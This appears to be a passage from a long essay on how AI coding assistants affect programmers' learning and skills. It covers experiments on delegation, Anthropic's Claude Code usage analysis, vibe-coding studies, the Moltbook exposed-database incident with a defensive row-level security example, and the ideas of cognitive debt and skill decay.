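In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 beside the problem, already loaded with the solution, so they could just type "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

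People who had been given AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the group without AI. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying. That rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more people who struggled with fractions probably stayed in the AI group.

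In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77% (d = 0.20), and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer significant. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, the gaps were larger, with 76% solved against 89% and 8% skipped against 1%. The gap in problems solved appeared in all three experiments, but the evidence that people give up sooner is less consistent.

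After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had mainly used the AI:

| Group | People | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI, and those who asked for answers did worse. Similarly, in the Trio trial, people who asked conceptual questions scored higher than those who delegated everything to AI.

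However, this comparison is unreliable. The people who ignored the AI solved every problem alone, just like those who never had it, yet they scored 12 points higher. Ignoring an assistant is very unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but it had only three easy questions and may have missed differences in ability.

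Payment also didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may have skipped problems to finish sooner. A programmer who has to get a program working has more reason to keep trying.

### Whether these tools bring back the work that AI removed

If people learn from AI-written code only by tracing it, repairing it or filling in gaps, they may be doing the implementation work they had meant to delegate. Typing over code and turning an outline into Python clearly bring that work back, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues advise against both. Other methods mostly make learners do the thinking. With lead and reveal, the learner decides what should happen next and the AI writes the line. Utah State's students had to explain their decisions but didn't have to write the code.

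The distinction is less clear for tracing, which means following every detail of the code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues warn against too much repetitive tracing, yet trace-and-predict had the highest average score in their second study. That lead could be due to chance, but it would fit Artigue's argument that people learn about ideas partly by carrying out techniques.

The objection is more convincing about time. In the bug-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, writing code by hand took about 1.7 times as long as writing it with a chat assistant. Techniques that take 1.8 or 2.7 times as long as receiving the code could therefore use up all the time AI saves, although the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. At Utah State, Fowles and colleagues found no evidence that students spent less time on assignments, or typed less, than students had under the ban. They suggest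 that students were preparing for the interviews.

A learner might accept this drawback for a few months and then start delegating, much as Buchberger proposed for algebra software. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the learner could have gained by writing code by hand for the same number of hours. Kazemitabaar and colleagues didn't include a group that did this, so we can't tell from their experiments whether working on AI-written code is the better way to learn.

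## People without programming training who direct coding agents

Many people who build software with AI have no plans to learn programming. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) note in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* that the head of Replit, a company whose service turns prompts into working apps, has claimed that 75% of its customers never write a line of code. The paper uses "vibe coding" to mean building software through prompts without looking at the code. People who work this way may know nothing about code, but they often know a lot about the job the software has to do.

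### Success rates in 400,000 sessions

In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people mostly decided what to build and left the code to Claude. Anthropic also compared how often different kinds of user succeeded, which gives some idea of how much knowing the job helps.

An AI model read each transcript and inferred the user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents involved. It had instructions not to treat coding as a sign of a software job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts counted as a lawyer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

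The model also assessed whether people had achieved their goals. A verified success also needed firm evidence, which could be passing tests, changes saved to the project's history, or the user saying the result was right.

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. The two groups at least partly succeeded in 89% and 88% of sessions, respectively. The verified figures are lower because they exclude partial successes and successes without firm evidence.

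The five-point gap is small, but the second group includes people who can program. Scientists were among its largest occupations, and many scientists write code. The two groups may also have attempted tasks of different difficulty. An engineer changing a large existing program probably has a harder task than a lawyer who needs a short script, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have adjusted the percentages for this.

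### How the model rated expertise

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must follow and catching a case it got wrong.

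| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed without writing any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and adjust for whether the user had a software job. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Anthropic concludes that success depends more on knowing a field well than on being able to write code.

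The ratings don't separate knowledge of computing from knowledge of a field such as accounting or law, though. Some users presumably earned high ratings for each. Anthropic's own example of an expert is someone with deep knowledge of the program's code and technical environment.

The same model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, which makes the user look less expert. A request for tests can count twice, as a sign of expertise and, if the tests pass, as evidence of success. Novices also had fewer partial successes, which don't require tests, so this double counting can't explain the whole gap. But the model's general impression of a session could have influenced both ratings. Anthropic reports that a strong reference model gave the same classifications in most sessions, which tests consistency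 more than accuracy.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from the message that people in any occupation can use it. But it also published the poor results for novices, and the success rates for people outside software are high enough to support the modest claim that someone who knows a field well can often get working code without being a programmer. The analysis didn't test what people learned or whether they understood any computing concepts, and it didn't track what happened to the code after the session.

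### Faults that an accountant can see

Suppose an accountant asks Claude for a script that matches bank payments to invoices. The first version looks for a payment only in the same month as the invoice, so an invoice dated 31 January appears unpaid if the money arrived on 2 February. An accountant would expect some payments to arrive the month after the invoice and could tell Claude to allow for them.

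Another fault has nothing to do with accounting. A customer pays an invoice for $3.30 in two parts, $1.10 and $2.20. The script adds them up and checks whether the total is exactly 3.3:

`1.1 + 2.2 == 3.3`

Python evaluates the comparison as false because it stores these decimals as binary approximations, and their sum comes out as 3.3000000000000003. The invoice therefore appears unpaid. The accountant may never have heard of binary approximations, but can see that the customer has paid and ask Claude why the script shows otherwise. A current model would very probably find the cause.

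Knowledge of the field is enough here because both faults produce a wrong entry in a report that the accountant knows how to read.

### What predicted success at building apps

Thorgeirsson and colleagues measured knowledge of computing separately. They recruited 100 students in Zurich, all of whom had taken an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming. Each student built three small web apps by prompting an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The students could try each app but could not see its code.

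The researchers gave students working sample apps rather than written instructions, which students might have pasted into a prompt. The students explored each sample, then had to describe it well enough for the agent to copy or extend it. One sample was a meal planner with limits on cost and nutrition. Another had deliberately meaningless labels so that the agent couldn't guess its purpose. A researcher scored the features of the apps the students built without knowing who had built each one.

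The students also took three tests. The computer science test had 12 questions about definitions, tracing code and completing it, all in a notation not tied to any programming language. For the writing test, they explained a technical concept to a non-expert in 300 to 450 words. The third tested general reasoning.

| Test | Correlation with app scores | After adjusting for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
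| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning | 0.35 | |

Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 means that in a random pair of these students, the one with the higher computer science score would have built the better apps about 63% of the time. For two students with equal reasoning scores, the figure is about 59%. With 100 students, the adjusted correlation of 0.28 could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.45. The adjusted result for writing was not statistically significant.

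Computer science knowledge modestly predicted success, accounting for 15% of the variation in app scores, or 21% together with writing. Students who said they used language models more often tended to build worse apps (a correlation of −0.26), though this may be because weaker students use AI more.

Students couldn't see the code, so knowing how to read it couldn't help them directly. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science courses may instead help by teaching people to break a problem into parts, or by giving them vocabulary for describing programs. In a study they cite, Lucchetti and colleagues found that the amount of necessary information in beginners' prompts mattered most and that replacing vague terms with more precise ones had little effect, which makes vocabulary the less likely explanation.

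The study didn't randomly assign anyone to learn computer science, so the students who knew more about it may also have been more interested in building apps. Everyone had taken at least one course, so the results don't show how well a complete beginner would do. A newer model might fill in more of what a weak prompt leaves out. The average app score with Claude Sonnet 4 was only 45%, partly because some students ran out of time.

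These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Claude Code users brought problems from their own work, where knowing the field helps a lot. The Zurich students all had the same sample apps, so knowing a field gave nobody much of an advantage. But the Zurich tasks required no server-side programming, and the scores covered only what a user of the app could see. Neither study was designed to catch faults that the person who asked for the app couldn't see.

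### A database that anyone could read

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, had a fault of this kind when it became popular in January 2026. Its founder said, "I didn't write a single line of code", and credited AI with carrying out "a vision for the technical architecture". In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz says its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way to read and change the whole database.

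They could see about 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts. They could also see 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to people's OpenAI accounts.

A web app runs partly in the visitor's browser and partly on a server. Visitors download the browser part, so they can read it, change it or ignore it, but they can't change the code on the server. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service that lets an app's browser code request data directly. Each request includes a key, and Wiz found Moltbook's key in the code that every visitor downloaded.

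Supabase intends the visible key to be public, and the key only identifies the project. Row-level security, a set of database rules about which rows each person may read or change, is supposed to protect the data, but Moltbook didn't have those rules. When the researchers used the key to request the names and tokens of three agents, the database returned the tokens instead of the empty list or error it should have returned.

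The owner of an online shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the shop's website has a page where customers see their orders, and its browser code requests only the orders of whoever has logged in. The page works perfectly. But a stranger can copy the key, ignore the page and ask the database for every order. To prevent this, the database needs a rule of its own, which in Supabase could look like this:

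```
alter table orders enable row level security;

create policy "own orders only" on orders
for select using (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

The first line turns the protection on. The rule then lets people read an order only if their identity, which Supabase checks itself, matches the customer on the order. A stranger who asks for every order now gets none. Nothing changes for customers who use the website normally, so the owner can't tell from the orders page whether the rule exists.

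### A missing concept or a missing detail

Wiz traces the problem to a single configuration setting. The reason for using that setting and the commands above is that visitors control whatever runs in their browsers, so the server has to check every request. That reason is a concept because it applies to almost any web app with private data, while the setting's name and the commands are details of one product.

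Someone who understood this but didn't know Supabase's commands could still have asked the agent what would stop a stranger from requesting the whole database, then had it try the request without logging in. As with the shop that charged customers twice, the builder could have checked for the fault without reading the code, but only by thinking of the right test.

That doesn't prove Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, lacked the concept. He is chief executive of a company called Octane AI, according to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20000 emails*. He may have understood servers and browsers well but never checked what the AI had done. Experts also forget to apply what they know, as the binary search bug showed.

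The repairs also don't show whether the person making them understood the general rule. The first fix, 83 minutes after Wiz reported the problem, protected three tables. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts, and later that more tables were open. The last fix came almost three hours after the report. Someone thinking about the general rule might have checked every table at once, for both reading and writing, but in an emergency it also makes sense to protect the most sensitive data first.

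Someone who only half understands the concept can make the wrong repair. Keys that let an app spend money or use a paid service do need to stay on the server, and Wiz's *Common security risks in vibe coded apps* recommends sending requests that need them through a function that runs there. But someone who remembered only that keys don't belong in browsers might have tried to hide Moltbook's Supabase key and left the database open.

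Wes Bos, a professional web developer, described a similar problem on the podcast Syntax. He had asked Cursor to restrict some pages of a small app to people with a particular cookie, a piece of data that the browser stores. Cursor put the check in the browser and added an error message that told visitors without access which cookie value would let them in. Bos knew where the check belonged, so the mistake was obvious to him.

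People who know a field can tell an agent what the software must do without being able to check that it does it. In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, Brunner (2026) describes meeting someone at a medical appointment who got the idea of building a patient management system from a video about how easy it is to build software with AI. Anyone who works in a medical practice knows that records are confidential, and could tell an agent that only staff may see them. The agent could respond with a login page that keeps strangers out of the app but not out of the database. The staff would log in, see the right records and have no reason to suspect a fault. In Anthropic's analysis, that session could count as a verified success if the staff told Claude that the app worked.

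### How common open databases are

Moltbook was not an isolated case. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports on a scan by Crissy Field, a Hamburg security company, of projects built with Lovable, another service that makes apps from prompts. Of 34,545 projects that used Supabase, 7,403 (about one in five) sent visitors database entries containing email addresses without requiring a login. People may have meant to publish some of those addresses.

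It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Another security company, UpGuard, scanned about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, regardless of who or what wrote their code. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page that advertises security checks, UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, or about 5%. But UpGuard checked each site only for a table named "users" and would have missed data in tables with other names, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

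Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes employees without engineering or security training who published internal tools on the open web, often without their company's oversight. The security company Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible items containing sensitive corporate data, out of 380,000 made or hosted with Lovable and three similar services.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of known vulnerabilities, reports inadequate row-level security in sites that Lovable generated up to April 2025. It rates the problem critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. But customers who don't know the difference between a browser and a server can do little to protect that data.

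Safer defaults can protect people who don't know the concept. Abbi Labs reports that since 30 October 2026, Supabase has no longer made new tables available to browser code automatically, although existing tables keep the access they had. A change of default helps every later user, like a correction to the Fortran compiler. But someone still has to decide who should see what. When the shop's orders page fails to load because the new table is closed, the owner will probably ask the agent to fix it, and the agent could do so by opening the table to everyone.

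## Engineers who have stopped writing most of their code

Most professional software engineers learned programming concepts by writing code for years, and now they write much less of it. In August 2025, Anthropic studied this change among its own staff by surveying 132 engineers and researchers, interviewing 53 of them, and analyzing 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025).

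On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Staff mostly delegated tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept high-level design for themselves. One engineer compared learning to trust Claude to starting to use Google Maps, first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

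These figures are rough. Staff who filled in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had to recall how much they had used AI 12 months earlier and choose a band such as 40–60%. They also gave their names to an employer that sells the product, which may have discouraged criticism. The interviewees were the first 53 people to reply, so the interviews are better evidence of what engineers hope for and worry about than of how many feel each way.

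### Delegation since August 2025

Anthropic's best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. Staff were already delegating more each month. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took in a session without human input rose from about 10 to 21. The share of sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%, so staff were starting to use Claude even for work they said they kept for themselves.

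Engineers delegate much more of their coding to AI in 2026, though the change is hard to measure. In *Stack Underflow* (The New Atlantis, June 2026), Jarett Malouf, an engineer at a large technology company, says engineers no longer write code and "hardly even look at it". He says they tell an agent to write something, then have it test the result and show that it works. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a study that followed professional engineers over time, participants reported that the time they spent writing code fell more than the time they spent on any other development task.

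In August 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, began an experiment in which developers would do some of their work without AI. Significantly more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI (METR, 2026).

### What engineers learn while debugging

One Anthropic employee advised aspiring engineers to get good at having AI write code and to "focus on learning higher level concepts and patterns". Another was glad to have learned to build linked lists, in which each item stores the location of the next, but cared more about what the code made possible. Programmers once had to build these lists themselves, but modern languages now supply them. A third engineer accepted the comparison between AI and higher-level languages but pointed out that most engineers lost a deep understanding of memory when they moved to those languages.

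Other staff worried about no longer learning things by accident. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant. But all that time, one engineer said, "you're building a model of how the system works", and this happens less when Claude goes straight to the fault. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could instantly recall them in conversation, but now has to ask AI.

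Some engineers weren't worried. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another admitted to losing skills but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". These opinions may all be accurate, because an engineer can learn about more systems while learning less about each.

### Supervising AI with skills that AI erodes

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which engineers need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose those skills by having Claude do the work. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to check Claude's work than about being unable to code alone.

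Checking an agent's work takes knowledge. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. But people don't always need to be able to write the code. Wes Bos recognised Cursor's misplaced access check because he understood the concept that such checks belong on the server, and he would have noticed it even if he had forgotten much of the syntax.

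Other mistakes, such as a stray semicolon that ends a C loop before it does anything, are visible only to someone who reads the code closely. Engineers who stop reading code may well get worse at spotting them. Agents and automated tests can catch many of these mistakes, so the paradox matters most for faults that tests miss and people can find only by reading the code.

### Naur's theory of programming

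The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had a different reason to worry about engineers who don't write their own programs. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up. He called this understanding a theory, and considered the code and its documentation secondary. Someone who has the theory of a program can do three things:

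- explain how each part of the program relates to the activity in the world that it handles
- explain why each part is the way it is
- work out how best to change the program when the world changes.

Naur thought that no text could fully convey a theory. To change a program well, programmers have to notice how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He argued that people recognise such similarities the way they recognise faces or tunes, without rules they could write down.

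His main example was a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to handle a slightly larger language. Group B had the code, full documentation and advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have destroyed its simple structure. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the later programmers' additions had made it useless.

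Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people keep running it. He called recovering the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and thought a new team should usually write a new program instead.

Naur's two cases (the other was a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories) make it believable that skilled programmers can have all the documents and still misunderstand a design. They don't prove the more absolute claim, because the documentation discussed at length the features that group B had overlooked, and group B might have done better with more time to study it.

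A theory of this kind is about one program, so unlike a concept such as recursion, it doesn't carry over to others. It is also distinct from the implementation, since a person can have it without remembering a line of the code. Someone who follows the advice to learn higher-level concepts could know many of them and still not know why their own program works as it does.

### Asking an agent to explain the code

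One objection to Naur is that an agent can now read an entire program and its documentation and explain any part on request. His own example gives this objection some support, because the features that group B overlooked were in the documentation, and a current agent that had read it might well have pointed them out. Naur's argument about rules doesn't exclude this, since language models learn to recognise similarities from examples rather than from written criteria.

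But people still have to know what to ask. Suppose the shop's payment program uses the order number as its idempotency key, so that a retry can't charge an order twice. A year later, the owner wants customers to be able to add items to an order after paying. A customer buys a $20 mug, then adds another to the order. The program requests $20 more with the same key, so the payment company returns the saved result of the first payment without taking any more money, and the shop sends two mugs for $20.

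An agent could explain the key perfectly, but that would help only if the owner thought to ask about it before adding the feature. A programmer who had chosen the key would probably remember assuming one payment per order and see the conflict. An agent making the change might see it too. The shop would then have a working program, but the owner still wouldn't have the theory.

An AI's explanations of why someone made a decision are less reliable. In VirtusLab's *How AI coding tools silently erode developer understanding*, Michał Grabowski writes that a colleague can often remember which alternatives they rejected. An AI that starts each session afresh has to reconstruct its reasons, and may invent them. VirtusLab sells help with this problem, but the point holds when nobody kept a record. Teams can keep their prompts and write down their decisions so the AI can consult them.

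The Trio and zic-zac-zoe experiments don't settle whether explanations help people understand, because only a few people in each asked the AI about code it had written.

Naur believed new programmers learn a theory by working closely with people who already have it. At Anthropic, some of that contact has disappeared. One employee said 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff ask for help less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams worked together.

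### Cognitive debt

In 2026, many people began to call this loss of understanding cognitive debt. The name comes from technical debt, the messy code that a team writes to save time now and has to work around later. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, helped popularise the term in a February post that described "a silent loss of shared theory", a reference to Naur. Storey (2026) proposed studying how cognitive debt builds up across teams.

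*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that got stuck in the eighth week of a course. Simple changes were breaking the program in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey distinguishes cognitive debt, a team's loss of shared understanding, from intent debt, its failure to write down goals and reasons, and the students had both.

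Storey acknowledges that developers have always worked with programs they only partly understood, but thinks AI makes this gap in understanding grow faster and harder to notice. The students' story doesn't show how much difference AI made, because there was no similar team working without it. Storey recommends that developers explain to each other code they didn't write, and warns that AI-written explanations can make a team seem to understand code when it doesn't. In a follow-up post, Storey says AI may also make this kind of thinking more visible if people use it deliberately.

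Oertel and colleagues use the term differently, defining individual cognitive debt as one person's insufficient understanding of a system for a particular task. They also cite a study of essay writing that applied the term to weaker brain activity in people using ChatGPT. Evidence of debt in one of these senses isn't necessarily evidence of it in the others.

The most direct measurement is their own bug-finding experiment, in which people missed somewhat more bugs in AI-assisted code than in handwritten code. Experience didn't seem to help. Among people who rated their own skills equally, each extra year of professional programming was associated with about 5% more time per bug. That result covers all the code, including what they had written by hand, and with only 35 participants it could depend on a few people.

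That experiment tested individuals on short pieces of code during a single session. Storey is concerned with teams working over months, and the evidence about them comes from what people report. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts and other informal sources. The writers described harder debugging, slower work and knowledge scattered across the team. People who have had trouble are more likely to write about it, so the review can't show how common these problems are.

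In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 developers build an application with their own tools.

Of those surveyed, 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. One such case was enough to agree, so the figure doesn't show how much of their work they didn't understand.

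Developers understood code better if they had written it or if it followed their team's conventions, and seniority made little difference. Shared conventions could therefore help people understand an agent's code, because they would already know the patterns it follows.

People may also understand more if they expect to need the knowledge later. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, on tasks that let people store information outside their heads. Doing so helped with the task but hurt performance on a surprise memory test. When people had to store information this way but knew about the test, the harm almost vanished. If programming works similarly, an engineer who expects to maintain a program may learn more from an agent's code than one who expects never to see it again.

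### Keeping a concept and acquiring one

Malouf had been coding for more than a decade when he took a coding test in 2026, partly to see whether he still could. "Suddenly I can't build a tree in Java," he wrote. He could describe the solution and even teach it, but he couldn't write it, and gave up.

A tree is a structure in which each item can lead to others below it. In one common kind, the binary search tree, smaller numbers go to the left of an item and larger ones to the right. That is most of the concept. This Java code adds a number:

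```
Node insert(Node node, int value) {
    if (node == null) return new Node(value);
    if (value < node.value)
        node.left = insert(node.left, value);
    else
        node.right = insert(node.right, value);
    return node;
}
```

Someone who remembers the concept could easily write `insert(node.left, value)` and forget the `node.left =` in front of it. The program would then create the new item but never attach it to the tree, so the number would be lost without an error message. Engineers who write such code every week rarely have to think about this.

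Malouf's experience suggests that people can keep a concept after losing the ability to implement it. But he learned the concept during years of writing code, so his experience doesn't show that people can acquire one without doing so. The same is true of the Anthropic engineer who was glad to have learned linked lists. A senior colleague credited learning software engineering "the hard way" for usually being able to tell what a correct answer should look like, and expected a beginner to need deliberate effort to develop that ability.

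So these engineers are weak evidence for the advice to learn only concepts, even though they seem to be the best examples of working with concepts alone. Their careers look more like Buchberger's order for teaching mathematics, in which students master a method by hand before letting software do it.

Even the evidence that these engineers retain programming concepts is weak. Malouf judged his own understanding, and nobody tested whether he could apply the idea to a new problem. Rockowitz writes in *Vibing Drupal* that working with agents has weakened his problem-solving as well as his coding.

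### Whether experienced programmers are losing skills

To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test experienced programmers without AI, let them delegate coding to it for some months, and test them again without it. They would also need a similar group that kept coding by hand, since people can do worse on a second test for other reasons. No known study has done this, so the evidence on experienced programmers consists of surveys and testimony.

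Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports evidence of skill loss among software engineers, based on the Trio trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026) and *Agents That Teach* (2026) also cite the trial as evidence of skill loss. The trial is good evidence that people learned less, but it doesn't show skill loss, because its participants were new to Trio and had no knowledge of it to lose.

In the most relevant survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements about programming with and without AI. People said that with AI they broke problems into parts less, read less documentation and made less use of debuggers, which let a programmer pause a program and step through it. The differences were larger among the 34 people with at least five years' experience.

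If those reports are accurate, experienced engineers are getting less practice at breaking problems down, which advocates of delegation usually expect people to keep doing themselves. But less practice doesn't prove that they have become worse at it. They also have more years without AI to compare with, and may remember those years selectively.

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Lenharo describes a study of specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of procedures before they had an AI tool, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the tool after its introduction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections. The study covered only 19 specialists, the patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect detection, and the average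 number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly.

Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Programmers could plausibly forget in the same way, but neither study shows how fast, or whether their grasp of concepts would fade too.

METR has struggled to find developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that a proper test will be hard to run. The developers who still agree may be the ones who delegate least, and so have lost the least skill.

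Some engineers practise on purpose. One at Anthropic occasionally does a task by hand even when Claude could do it. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) recommends a routine for newcomers that takes less time. It involves forming a hypothesis before prompting, reading the agent's changes, trying to predict what might fail, and sometimes working through a problem alone. It is unknown how much of this practice an engineer needs.
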